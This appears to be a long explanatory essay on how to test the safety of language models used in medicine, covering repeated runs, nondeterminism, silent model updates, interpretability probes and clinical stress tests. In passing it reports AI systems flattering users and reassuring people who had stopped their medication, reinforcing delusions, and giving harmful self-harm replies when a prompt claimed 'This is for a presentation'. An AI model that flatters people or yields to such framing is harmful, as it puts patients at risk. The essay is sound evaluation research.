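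Qwen's failures were concentrated in a minority of prompts, and 73% of prompts never failed in 150 runs. If every prompt had failed 7.5% of the time, about 1,840 would have failed at least once within five runs and almost all of them within 150. Assuming that the *p*ᵢ follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), the observed counts imply an *r* of about 0.6. The 28,470 answers of the five-run experiment therefore gave as much information about the overall failure rate as about 8,400 independent tests, and the 854,100 answers of the longer one as much as about 9,400. Collecting thirty times as many answers added only about an eighth more information about the overall rate, but it found hundreds more prompts that can fail.

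Running every prompt 150 times is expensive, so Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which prompts were most worth the extra runs. Of the 4,923 prompts that passed all five of Qwen's runs, 790 failed in the longer experiment. To find these hidden failures, the researchers fitted a statistical model of which wording and subjects tend to go with failure in the five-run results, then used it to rank the prompts that had passed. The top tenth of the ranking contained 25.4% of Qwen's hidden failures and 18.7% of Gemma's, compared with 10% for a random choice. A much simpler rule, which ranked prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed, found 24% for Qwen.

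That is useful, but about three-quarters of Qwen's hidden failures were outside the top tenth, so a low rank doesn't mean a prompt is safe. Testers also can't estimate the system's failure rate from the selected prompts, because the method picks prompts that are likely to fail. The method also needs known failures to learn from. Qwen failed on 771 prompts in the first five runs, but a clinical AI system with a single known severe failure would provide almost no data for the method to use.

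This work builds on accelerated prompt stress testing, in which the tester runs the same prompts many times, at several temperatures, and estimates how often each model fails. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) adapted the method from electronics, where engineers vary heat, voltage or vibration to make faults appear sooner. Broadwater put 90 AIR-Bench prompts to four models, first three times each at temperature zero and then up to 100 times. In the short test, GPT-OSS-20B scored 0.989 out of 1 and Gemma 3N E4B scored 0.978. In the long test at temperature zero, GPT-OSS-20B failed in 7.8% of its answers and Gemma 3N E4B in 19.5%.

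Broadwater concludes that shallow testing can hide large differences in reliability. But the number of repeats can't fully explain the difference between the two tests, because three runs and 100 runs of the same prompts estimate the same average. On the short test's scale, which gives half marks for failing to refuse clearly, Gemma's answers in the long test would have scored about 0.88. Chance is very unlikely to produce a gap that large, so the tests probably differed in grading or in some other way. The result also depends on what counts as a failure. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were incoherent text, and most of Gemma's were answers without a clear refusal. When only harmful answers are counted, the failure rates were 1.3% for GPT-OSS and 5.4% for Gemma.

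### When a clean record lowers confidence

A tester who repeats prompts at least knows which results belong together, but in other trials, tests may be correlated without anyone knowing. Salako and Zhao (2022) give several reasons for this in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*. Difficult inputs often arrive in clusters, as when a self-driving car enters a stretch of bad weather, and one failure can corrupt a program's internal state and cause the next.

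The model's two unknowns are the probability *x* that a test fails and the probability *λ* that a failure is followed by another. If *λ* = *x*, the tests are independent. If *λ* = 1, every result in the series is the same as the first.

Salako and Zhao combine this model with conservative Bayesian inference, the worst-case method described earlier, and find that passing more tests can eventually lower confidence in a system. Suppose a system fails slightly more than once in 10,000 uses, and every result in its trial copies the first. It has about a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many are run. A system that fails a tenth as often, with independent tests, has a 37% chance of passing 100,000 tests and about a 1 in 22,000 chance of passing a million. A long enough clean record is therefore stronger evidence of copied results than of a better system, so the assessor's confidence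 rises at first and then falls.

Slight doubt about whether the tests are independent can greatly raise the bound on the failure rate. In one of their examples, a system passes 100,000 tests without a failure. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, the 99% bound on the failure rate is 4.7 in 100,000. If the assessor allows a 0.35% chance that the tests are positively correlated, the bound rises to 1 in 10.

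Confidence doesn't collapse in this way if the software might have no faults, because fault-free software would explain a clean record just as well as tests that all repeat the first result. Few people would assume that an LLM might have no faults. A few failures can also help, since a mix of passes and failures rules out every test repeating the first, but the assessor then needs many more passes to make up for them.

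These are worst cases, and an assessor may have good reason to think the tests do differ. But that reason has to come from something other than the passes themselves, such as evidence that the inputs vary as they do in service and that the grader recognises failures. Perfect copies are also easy to produce by mistake. A fixed random seed makes the software repeat the same random draws, so 100 runs with one seed may be a single run repeated 100 times.

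### Why temperature zero doesn't settle the matter

Setting the temperature to zero makes the software always take the most probable next piece of text, so the same prompt should always get the same answer. A continuation that otherwise appears 1 time in 10,000, such as "today" after "You can stop the tablets", disappears. But on a prompt where "today" is the most probable piece, it appears every time. Temperature zero therefore tends to push each *p*ᵢ towards 0 or 1, which raises *r* without necessarily lowering the overall failure rate. In Broadwater's tests, GPT-OSS-20B failed about 8% of the time at temperature zero and about 3% at 0.8.

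In practice the answers may still differ, because computers store numbers with limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, gives an example. A computer evaluates (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ as 0, because it rounds 0.1 + 10²⁰ to 10²⁰, but it evaluates 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) as 0.1.

A shared server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which the server adds numbers, which can slightly change the results. When two candidates for the next piece of text are almost tied, that small difference can decide which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer builds on that choice. Willison (2025) quotes an article by the company Thinking Machines Lab, which concludes that identical requests get different output mainly because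 the server's load, and with it the batch size, varies.

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Same Patient, Different Order*, tested whether models repeat their answers to clinical prompts at temperature zero. They sent the same request 20 times for each of 12 combinations of model, prompt and seed setting. When the server handled one request at a time, the 20 answers were identical within each combination. When the server batched the request with others, four of the 12 combinations produced two or three different answers, and fixing the seed didn't prevent this. The answers to a question about a deteriorating patient all named the same urgent action but gave different kinds of shock as the reason. A hospital that tests a model on a server with no other traffic therefore can't assume that the answers will repeat when the server is busy.

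### Clinical agents that change their orders

A different order for a drug or a test can matter to a patient, while different wording may not. In their main experiment, Bellibatlu and colleagues tested agents, which are LLM systems that act through other software as well as answering questions. They used MedAgentBench, a simulated hospital record system in which an agent looks up patients, records observations, and orders tests, drugs and referrals. They ran each of 50 tasks five times on identical inputs, with two models at two temperatures, making 1,000 runs in total. The models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B, are small enough for a hospital to run on its own hardware, and the researchers used compressed versions of both.

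They compared orders only for tasks in which the agent placed at least one order in at least one of the five runs.

| Number of tasks | Qwen, temperature 0.05 | Qwen, 0.7 | Llama, 0.05 | Llama, 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With any order | 20 | 20 | 21 | 43 |
| Orders differed between runs | 3 | 10 | 11 | 43 |
| Order missing in some runs | 0 | 4 | 1 | 26 |
| Different code, value, drug or dose | 0 | 0 | 0 | 28 |
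| Pass/fail verdict changed | 0 | 0 | 8 | 21 |

With Llama at temperature 0.7, the orders differed between identical runs in all 43 tasks. In 26 tasks the agent ordered something in some runs and nothing in others. Of the 130 runs of those 26 tasks, 72 ended without an order, usually because the agent signalled that it had finished.

In 28 tasks, the medical content changed between runs. For a patient whose blood pressure was 118/77, the agent entered "118/77" under the code for systolic pressure in one run, 118 under the code for diastolic pressure in another, and 77 under the diastolic code in a third. In a task about low magnesium, the agent ordered a gram of magnesium in one run, and in another it recorded an observation instead.

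The benchmark's verdict hid much of this variation, because in 22 of the 43 tasks all five runs received the same failing verdict even though the orders differed. The simulator also reports success for any order whose contents it can read, regardless of the address the agent sent it to. In 12 tasks, the agent sent orders to different addresses on different runs. When the researchers sent the same order to two such addresses on the real record server, the server accepted it at one and rejected it at the other. An agent in the benchmark would have received a success message both times, so it would have had no reason to try again.

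MedAgentBench scores a single attempt at each task because one wrong action can have serious consequences. Bellibatlu and colleagues reply that this is a reason to repeat the task, since one attempt can't show whether the wrong action will recur. They also recommend reporting how often two runs of the same task differ, which was 78% of the time for Llama at temperature 0.7. The count of 43 out of 43 depends on using five runs, because every extra run is another chance for a difference to appear.

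The study is better evidence that this kind of variation exists than of how common it is. Both models performed poorly. Llama passed only 18% of its runs at temperature 0.7, and in no task did an agent pass every run while changing what it ordered. The results therefore show weak agents failing in inconsistent ways. In three of the five task types, ordering nothing is sometimes correct, so some runs that ordered nothing may have been right and the others wrong. The researchers used the first ten tasks of each type instead of a random sample. They also used the benchmark's original interface, in which agents must write the technical requests themselves. A later version removes that step, and GPT-4.1 reached 91% on it. Bellibatlu and colleagues accept that a frontier model might show none of the variation they found.

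### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

A more consistent system is not necessarily safer. Ten of the tasks asked the agent to record an observation. At temperature 0.05, Llama produced the same record in all five runs of each task and failed every run. At 0.7, its records varied in all ten tasks, and 28% of the runs passed. Qwen was as consistent as Llama had been at 0.05, and it passed every run.

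Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found a similar pattern with a different kind of consistency. They asked a model to produce something, such as an example of a medical concept, and then asked it whether its output met the original requirement. They also measured how often each of ten models repeated clinical mistakes that physicians had confirmed. The models that approved their own output more often also repeated more of the mistakes, even after the researchers controlled for scores on medical exam questions.

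The comparison covers only ten models, and it doesn't show that consistency causes mistakes. Within a single model, errors were no more common on the concepts where it was more consistent. Much of the association came from one test, which checks whether a model will produce and then approve a correct answer with incomplete reasoning. That resembles a common mistake in triage, where the advice is broadly right but leaves out when to seek emergency care. A model that makes such an omission when writing may well fail to detect it when checking. Agreement between a model's answer and its own review is therefore weak evidence that the answer is safe.

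### Scores that count the worst answer

Some measures combine correctness with consistency. One is pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds in all *k* attempts at a task, averaged over tasks. If attempts are independent, it is the average of (1 − *p*ᵢ)ᵏ, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of failure on task *i*. Two systems that each fail in 10% of runs can have very different scores. If a system fails 10% of the time on every task, its pass^10 is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If it always fails on one-tenth of the tasks and never on the rest, its pass^10 is 90%. A higher pass^k therefore doesn't by itself mean that fewer patients receive a dangerous answer.

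Worst-at-k is a similar measure for answers with graded scores. The tester collects several answers to each case, draws *k* at random, and takes the lowest score. Worst-at-k is the expected value of that lowest score, averaged over cases. If every answer scores either 1 or 0, it is the same as pass^k.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, applied worst-at-k to 60 cases chosen from their Clinical Safety-Effectiveness Dual-Track Benchmark (CSEDB), a set of 2,069 questions in Chinese. They collected ten answers per case from each of six models at temperature 1. At *k* = 10, the measure is the lowest of the ten scores. DeepSeek-R1 scored between about 0.6 and 0.8 for *k* from 1 to 3, and about 0.4 at *k* = 10. OpenAI's o3 fell to about 0.4 by *k* = 5. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-235B lost two-thirds of their scores by *k* = 10, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet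 ended below 0.1. MedGPT, a specialised medical model, did best but lost about a third.

Nine of the paper's authors, including the first, work for Medlinker, the company that makes MedGPT. The result may still be right, but someone without a stake in it should repeat the comparison before anyone relies on the ranking. Claude scored 0.10 for diagnosing common conditions on the full benchmark, while every other model scored at least 0.55, so something may have gone wrong in the test. All six models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

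The drop in score from one answer to the worst of ten is harder to dismiss, because it appears in every model, including the company's own. But part of it may come from the grader, DeepSeek-R1, which was one of the six models tested. Taking the lowest of ten scores also picks out the grader's harshest mistakes. If a grader wrongly failed 5% of perfect answers, independently each time, a perfect system would get a worst-at-10 score of only about 0.6.

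## What does testing lose when the model's workings are hidden?

Repeated runs can show how often a system fails on a prompt, but not why it fails or which other prompts will cause the same failure. Engineers can often answer these questions about ordinary software by reading the code, but for several reasons they may be unable to do so with a clinical AI system.

The vendor may keep details secret, such as the model's training data, the documents the product looks up, how it filters answers, and its system prompt (the standing instructions that the software adds to every conversation). Disclosing these details would solve that problem. The tester may also lack access to the weights because the model runs on the vendor's servers. Releasing the weights would solve this, as it has for open models such as Qwen and Llama. But neither step would make the weights interpretable. Kirgis, Hawriluk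 and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, point out that even full transparency would not fully explain a chatbot's behaviour.

Disclosure is still useful because, without it, a tester cannot check whether the model saw the test questions in training or know when the product has changed. Armoundas and Singh (2026), in *Total product lifecycle regulatory considerations and recommendations for generative AI-enabled medical devices*, argue that nobody can assess a model's error rate or drift without knowing its training data. That is too strong, since anyone can measure errors on fresh cases.

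### What engineers gain by reading ordinary software

A simple program might calculate a drug dose as 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, up to a maximum of 1,000 milligrams. A reviewer who reads the code can spot a missing maximum or a wrong unit before anyone runs a test. If every test patient weighs 66 kilograms or less, a coverage tool, which records the lines that tests run, will show that the line applying the maximum never ran. The code also shows which inputs the program handles in the same way. It multiplies every weight too low to reach the maximum dose by 15, so a correct dose at 20 kilograms is good evidence of a correct dose at 21. A few tests, mostly near the weight at which the maximum takes effect, can therefore replace thousands.

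None of this carries over directly to an LLM. Engineers can review the code that runs the model, but that code performs much the same arithmetic for every question, and what the model has learned about medicine is in the weights. A single question about hay fever may run nearly every line, so full coverage is easy to reach and means little. The code has no separate branch for anti-seizure drugs that a tool could report as untested. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, adds that traditional testing relies on repeatable behaviour and a clear standard for the right result, and machine learning systems often provide neither.

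It is also unknown which questions an LLM handles alike. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) put moral dilemmas to ten models in 23 configurations and varied how the question asked for a rating. In the typical configuration, the form of the question accounted for about 90% of the variation in ratings of the same dilemma, and random differences between repeats for about 10%. LLMs may respond differently to medical questions, but health products show similar signs. NDTV reports that when researchers tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's consumer health tool, its crisis alerts appeared inconsistently across scenarios involving suicidal thoughts.

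A pass on one case is therefore weak evidence about a similar one. If a system sends a man who reports "crushing chest pain" to hospital, a tester can't point to anything in the software that guarantees it would do the same for "chest a bit tight, prob nothing". The tester has to sample many cases and count failures instead, which is partly why the required samples are so large.

### How evidence expires

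A failure-free record applies only to the model version tested, and the vendor of a hosted model can change that version without any visible change in the hospital's software.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without announcing it prominently. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It also reassured people who said they had stopped taking their medication, as Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* reports. The rollout began on a Thursday. OpenAI changed the system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about a day. In less than a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to the old model, the new model, the new model with a different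 system prompt, and the old model again.

Kirgis and colleagues found a change in the opposite direction. They simulated conversations about delusions, mania and conspiracy theories, with another AI playing the user. In August 2025, the model OpenAI offered to developers as gpt-5-chat-latest showed about ten times as much harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing delusions, as helpful behaviour. In October, they repeated the test with the same model name and the same 14 opening prompts, and the ratio had roughly reversed. GPT-4o's results barely changed between the two dates, so a difference in how the tests were run is a less likely explanation. Fourteen conversations is a small sample, but the change was very large.

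Even openly announced upgrades can make answers riskier. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, collected 15,555 real health conversations from ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, and had another LLM rate their safety. Among 240 people who took health questions to both GPT-5 and its successor GPT-5.1, the share of high-risk conversations rose from 19.0% to 27.8%. "High-risk" here includes answers rated only somewhat unsafe, so these are not rates of severe harm. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, so a model that keeps people talking longer will look riskier even if its individual replies are no worse. The researchers caution that they can't fully separate the effect of the model from the effect of when people used it.

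Another test supports their result. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) gave models prompts about suicide and self-harm, with the added claim "This is for a presentation". GPT-5 gave harmful replies to 13% of them, GPT-5.1 to 54% and GPT-5.2 to 23%. The paper focuses on a competing chatbot, Ash, which did better than all three. That is a reason to be wary of how it compares Ash with ChatGPT, but it hardly explains why GPT-5.1 did so much worse than GPT-5.

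A model's medical knowledge can improve while its other behaviour gets worse. In *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*, Baskaran, Sirikonda and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT's GPT-4 twice, 18 months apart, on the same 191 multiple-choice questions for the UK medical licensing exam. Its score rose from 88.0% to 93.7%. They couldn't determine why, because ChatGPT doesn't let users choose a dated version. Some answers can also get worse even when the average improves. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Gemini changed its answers to seven of 12 scenarios in under a year, Copilot to five and ChatGPT to four. Some of the new answers were closer to medical guidelines, and others were further from them.

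### Regression testing and version pinning

The usual precaution is regression testing, in which developers rerun a fixed set of tests after each change and compare the results. It can reveal large changes in common behaviour. In 2023, *On the limitations of large language models in clinical diagnosis* ran 75 cases through two versions of GPT-4, and the number of correct diagnoses fell from 29 to 19.

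It is much less useful for rare failures. Suppose an update raises the rate of severe failures tenfold, from 1 in 100,000 answers to 1 in 10,000. Testing 1,000 representative prompts would probably still reveal none, and bounding the new version's rate at 1 in 10,000 would take another 30,000 failure-free tests. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during its first year. Grading 30,000 answers after each update, at five minutes per answer, would take one physician about six years in total.

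Random variation also complicates the comparison. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites tests from 2023 in which repeated runs of the same model version disagreed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. At those rates, between 28 and 70 answers in 1,000 would change without any update. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) describes a programming task that Claude Sonnet 4 passed one day and failed the next, and suggests that the vendor had silently changed something. That is possible, but a single rerun can't rule out chance.

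Testers could save work after a model update if they could predict which questions the model would answer worse and rerun only those. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no method of predicting this that worked in all cases, even when it measured changes inside the model.

Regression tests also check only for problems that somebody thought to include. Before the GPT-4o update, OpenAI's automated test results looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. It later called the release the wrong decision and began adding tests for sycophancy.

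Version pinning tries to prevent the change by having the developer request a dated version of the model instead of the latest one. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) suggests this for evaluations. The developer still has to trust the vendor not to change anything behind that name. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports running the same non-medical experiment on a dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026. All eight runs in May showed a strong effect, and all eight in June showed none. The paper attributes this to a silent model update, although a change elsewhere in the vendor's service might also explain it.

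*A critical assessment of using ChatGPT for extracting structured data* used a dated version of GPT-3.5 at temperature zero to extract details such as tumour stage from clinical notes. Results from April and May 2023 agreed on 91.3% of the key details. Without two runs on the same day, nobody can tell how much of the disagreement came from a change in the service.

Testing a pinned model also leaves out the product around it. Kirgis and colleagues found that GPT-4o referred users to outside help 40 times as often in ChatGPT as through the developer API, even though OpenAI offers that API for studying the model used in ChatGPT. Safety results from one may therefore not apply to the other.

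A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can freeze the model, the prompt and the surrounding software, but medicine will keep changing. A frozen system can become more dangerous if it keeps recommending a treatment that doctors have since found to be harmful. *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models* (2025) tested seven models on 4,290 invented cases based on changes to clinical guidelines, and their performance varied with the type of change.

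### Are drugs a good comparison?

The precise mechanism of some widely used drugs is unknown, and researchers have had to revise the accepted explanation for others, as Balendran, Benchoufi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Algorithmovigilance, lessons from pharmacovigilance*. Regulators approve drugs mainly because trials show that they help patients and are acceptably safe. These trials don't rule out rare harms either. Studies before approval generally have no more than 3,000 participants, and by the rule of three, a serious reaction that none of 3,000 people had could still affect 1 in 1,000. If this evidence is good enough for drugs, it seems inconsistent to demand a full explanation of software that gives advice. A well-run trial also measures what happens to patients even when the explanation is wrong or missing.

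This is a good reply to the claim that an opaque system can never be safe enough to use, but it gives little reason to expect evidence about AI to last as long or apply as widely as evidence about drugs. A tablet has the same active ingredient today as it had in the original trial, so evidence about it can accumulate for decades. When a vendor updates a chatbot, it is uncertain how much of the old evidence still applies.

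Patients also respond differently to drugs, but doctors know to ask about many of the factors involved, such as age, pregnancy, kidney disease and other medicines. An LLM's answer can also depend on how the question is worded, and nobody has a list of the wordings that make an answer dangerous. *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy* cites an analysis in which Gilbert and colleagues name the near-infinite range of inputs and outputs and the lack of stable versions as obstacles to regulating LLMs as medical devices.

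A higher dose of a drug usually has a stronger effect, so researchers can also look for harm at high doses and use the results to choose a safer dose. LLMs have no equivalent setting. Raising the temperature does not reliably increase failures. In Broadwater's tests, GPT-OSS-20B failed more often at zero than at 0.8.

An AI system is safer to retest than a drug. A doctor can sometimes give a drug again to find out whether it caused a reaction, but this may hurt the patient. A tester can put the same question to an AI system a thousand times without hurting anyone, if somebody kept the conversation and the same version is still available. The physicians in the bromide case didn't have the conversation, and the model named in both lawsuits is no longer available in ChatGPT.

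### What access to the inside can add

A tester with more access can look at the probabilities the model assigned to each piece of text, or at its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes before producing each piece. Some methods use these signals to estimate the rates of very rare failures, and researchers have also tried to use them to recognise individual mistakes.

Text probabilities can be misleading. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a model that wrongly diagnosed anticholinergic toxicity, a kind of drug poisoning. The model produced the term in five pieces, beginning with "Ant". Its uncertainty was very high at "Ant", but after that piece the rest of the term was almost certain to follow. Most of the pieces therefore had high probabilities even though the diagnosis was wrong.

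Activations may contain more information. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, to distinguish correct from incorrect medical answers using the activations of four small open models. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The probes' AUROC was 0.06 to 0.11 higher than that of two measures of the model's uncertainty. But the probes only matched the simpler method of asking the model whether the answer is correct and reading the probability of "Yes".

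The probes lost only about 0.03 on unfamiliar medical specialties, but 0.12 and 0.21 on two other sets of exam questions. Mishra and colleagues conclude that probes are not yet a standalone safety check.

Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability without actionability*, tested Qwen 2.5 7B on a task closer to patient care. Of the 400 patient cases they gave it, 144 contained a hazard such as an overdose or a heart emergency. In its answers, the model flagged only 65 of these hazards, or 45%. But a probe trained on its activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.982, which Basu and colleagues take as evidence that the model represents hazards it fails to mention.

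The probe's score may overstate this. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases but only 68 of the 256 harmless ones, and the rest were real patient messages. A probe that detected only the physician's writing would score about 0.83. The actual probe scored much higher, so it probably also detected something about the hazards, but how much is unclear.

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing the activations. Their results suggest that being able to detect a problem inside a model doesn't mean being able to fix it. Their most successful method fixed 19 of Qwen's 79 misses but made 4 of its 65 correct answers wrong. Another method changed no answers. A third, on a different model, fixed 17 of 85 misses but made 25 of 47 correct answers wrong, and changing concepts at random did about as well.

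Researchers have also used interpretability tools to investigate why a clinical model makes a known kind of mistake. *PSF-Med* (2026) studies medical models that answer questions about images and sometimes change their answer when the question is reworded. It investigates these changes in MedGemma 4B with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's activations down into features that people may be able to interpret.

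These studies examined small open models and failures common enough to collect in large numbers. They don't show that an inspector could find an unknown, rare failure in one of the large hosted systems that most people use, let alone establish that none exists.

A probe could still reduce the number of answers physicians have to read. Suppose 1 answer in 100,000 is dangerous, and the probe flags 95% of dangerous answers and 5% of safe ones. Physicians would then read about 5,000 of every 100,000 answers and miss only 1 dangerous answer in 20. But the 95% rate would have to hold for the rare failures themselves, and measuring it would require a good number of examples of them.

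## What do stress tests show, and what do they leave unknown?

A stress test uses inputs that are likely to provoke dangerous answers, so testers can find those answers much faster. The made-up system, for example, gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 10 questions about stopping anti-seizure drugs and handles everything else well. A random sample of 30,000 inputs would miss this fault 74% of the time, because only about three of them would be about stopping those drugs. A stress test of 30 questions on that topic would expose the fault 96% of the time.

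A single dangerous answer proves that the system can fail on questions of that kind. It doesn't show how often patients will receive such an answer, since that also depends on how often they ask such questions.

### How testers find hard cases

One way to choose cases is to list everything that could go wrong, as safety engineers do in aviation and other industries. In *MATRIX*, Lim, He and colleagues (2025) did this for chatbots that take a patient's medical history. AI developers, a clinician and a safety specialist listed 17 kinds of input a patient might give and 28 ways the chatbot should behave. They then used a set of keywords to think of ways each behaviour could go wrong, and arrived at 40 hazardous scenarios.

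The researchers tested five models on 14 of these scenarios in ten clinical areas, with an LLM playing the patient. Each model had 420 conversations. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, passing 69% of them, while the much smaller Llama-3-8B passed 20%. The models did worst on emergencies. When the emergency fell within the subject of the consultation, they handled it correctly 18% of the time on average, and none managed more than 30%. A random sample of routine follow-up conversations might have contained hardly any emergencies, so it could easily have missed this weakness.

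Red teaming, in which people try out a system and look for failures, can reveal hazards that nobody had thought to list. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in August 2024 where 46 clinicians and technical specialists spent about two hours testing four models. They asked the kinds of questions a well-meaning clinician might ask, and reported 32 prompts that drew potentially harmful answers. In one case, GPT-4o described a significant improvement after a participant gave it two copies of the same X-ray of a severely curved spine, one labelled as before surgery and the other as after.

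Two to four months later, the organisers reran the prompts, and the model that had originally failed did so again in 27 of 37 attempts. The other ten may reflect a change to the model or random variation. Prompts that had caused a failure in one model also caused it in others in 62 of 103 attempts, so many of the weaknesses were not peculiar to one product. Balazadeh and colleagues acknowledge that the workshop couldn't estimate how common harmful answers were, because participants recorded only failures. Most medical red teaming is also narrow, dealing with isolated subjects or using small sets of prompts, according to *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation* (2026).

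Testers can also take a case that a system handles well and change details that shouldn't affect the advice. In *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) changed how a patient's story was told in six ways, using 240 cases. All seven of their models did well on the clean versions, but their results differed sharply on the altered ones. Some compressed models seldom changed their answers and so looked stable, even though their performance had collapsed.

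A single question can't reveal the kind of mistake that both lawsuits against OpenAI allege, which develops over a long conversation. Someone may mention suicidal thoughts only in passing, after many messages. A reply that is harmless once may also do harm if the chatbot keeps repeating it and never addresses the risk. *VERA-MH* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 100 invented users. Clinicians decided that 30 should be at high risk of suicide, 30 at medium risk, 30 at low risk and 10 at none. An LLM plays each user in two conversations of up to 30 turns, and a second LLM checks, among other things, whether the chatbot notices the risk, asks about it and guides the user to human help.

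Stress test results depend on how well the simulated users imitate real ones. In early versions of VERA-MH, the simulated users wrote several grammatical paragraphs at a time and thanked the chatbot profusely. After the designers told them to leave when the conversation was no longer useful, many left in apparent frustration. Lim and colleagues asked 13 members of the public to compare simulated consultations with real ones, without saying which was which. In three of four pairs, most people thought the simulated one was more realistic. This is a good result for the simulator, but it also suggests that people judge realism poorly, so their approval is weak evidence that real patients would behave the same way.

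Developers can turn a known mistake into a test and run it on other models. Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues (2025) automated this process in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*. LLMs played both patient and doctor, LLM judges assessed the conversations, and the researchers extracted 7,010 mistakes from them. In one, the LLM doctor offered an antidepressant to a patient taking ibuprofen and told the patient there were no major interactions, although the combination can cause bleeding in the gut. An LLM then turned each mistake into a single question meant to provoke it again. If GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both answered safely, the program could write a harder version and try once more.

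In 3,390 cases, at least one of the two models repeated the mistake. Medical experts reviewed 299 of these and confirmed 211 distinct mistakes, which became a benchmark called MedMistake-Bench. The best of 12 models, GPT-5.2, answered 53% of the questions correctly. This kind of test can show whether a new version still makes an old mistake and whether competing products share it. But the benchmark includes only questions that GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro had already got wrong, so GPT-5.2's 47% error rate doesn't estimate how often it fails patients. Proniakin and colleagues acknowledge this bias and suggest that it may explain why Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 20%.

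### The NOHARM benchmark

The NOHARM benchmark uses a more ordinary task, in which a doctor asks for a specialist's advice. The 2026 version of *First, do NOHARM* draws on electronic consultations that primary care physicians sent to specialists about real patients at Stanford Health Care. Three physicians searched random samples drawn from 4,356 consultations for cases with enough detail and clinical significance. They altered details to protect the patients' identities, and specialists approved ten cases in each of ten specialties.

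An LLM then proposed 20 changes to each case, such as adding an item of medical history. For each case, specialists picked 10 changes that would make it look different without changing the right advice. The benchmark therefore has 100 base cases and 1,000 variants, for a total of 1,100 items.

To decide which answers were harmful, the researchers had eight LLMs suggest good and bad actions for every case, and merged the suggestions into 4,249 possible actions. Three physicians rated each action on a nine-point scale. They came from a panel of 29, of whom 23 were specialists or subspecialists. An error counts as severe only if all three rated the possible harm as severe. An LLM judge compares each system's answer with the ratings, looking for vital actions it omits and dangerous ones it includes.

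In one case, a 68-year-old woman with advanced melanoma had a severe reaction to an infusion of nivolumab, a cancer drug, but wanted to continue the treatment. GPT-5.5 advised cancelling the next dose and sending her urgently to an allergy specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro proposed giving her drugs to dampen the reaction, then going ahead with a slower infusion. The researchers give Gemini's answer as an example of a weaker response.

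One study tested 20 recent LLMs and four clinical tools that look up medical sources before answering. The systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, with the four clinical tools having the lowest rates. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions.

The researchers also calculated the effect of the doctor doing nothing, which had the potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than any of the LLMs. Because doing nothing omits every necessary action, only those cases allowed a severe omission. If omissions accounted for four-fifths of the worst system's 24.6%, it left out a vital action in about half of the cases that required one. Doing better than "do nothing" is therefore an easy standard to meet. A fairer comparison is with physicians, whom the researchers tested in a separate randomized study.

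Every model did worse on the variants, even though the right advice was the same. Scores fell less for the clinical tools than for the general LLMs.

The harm rates assume that someone follows the advice directly and adds nothing to it. In practice, a doctor might order a missing test anyway or refuse to give a dangerous drug. The LLM judge also often counts an action as missing if the answer implies it without stating it. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up, which a doctor with a narrow question may not have expected the answer to cover. The researchers warn that their figures describe the selected cases and are not rates of real clinical events. The physicians chose the cases for their significance and took ten from each specialty, regardless of how often doctors consult it.

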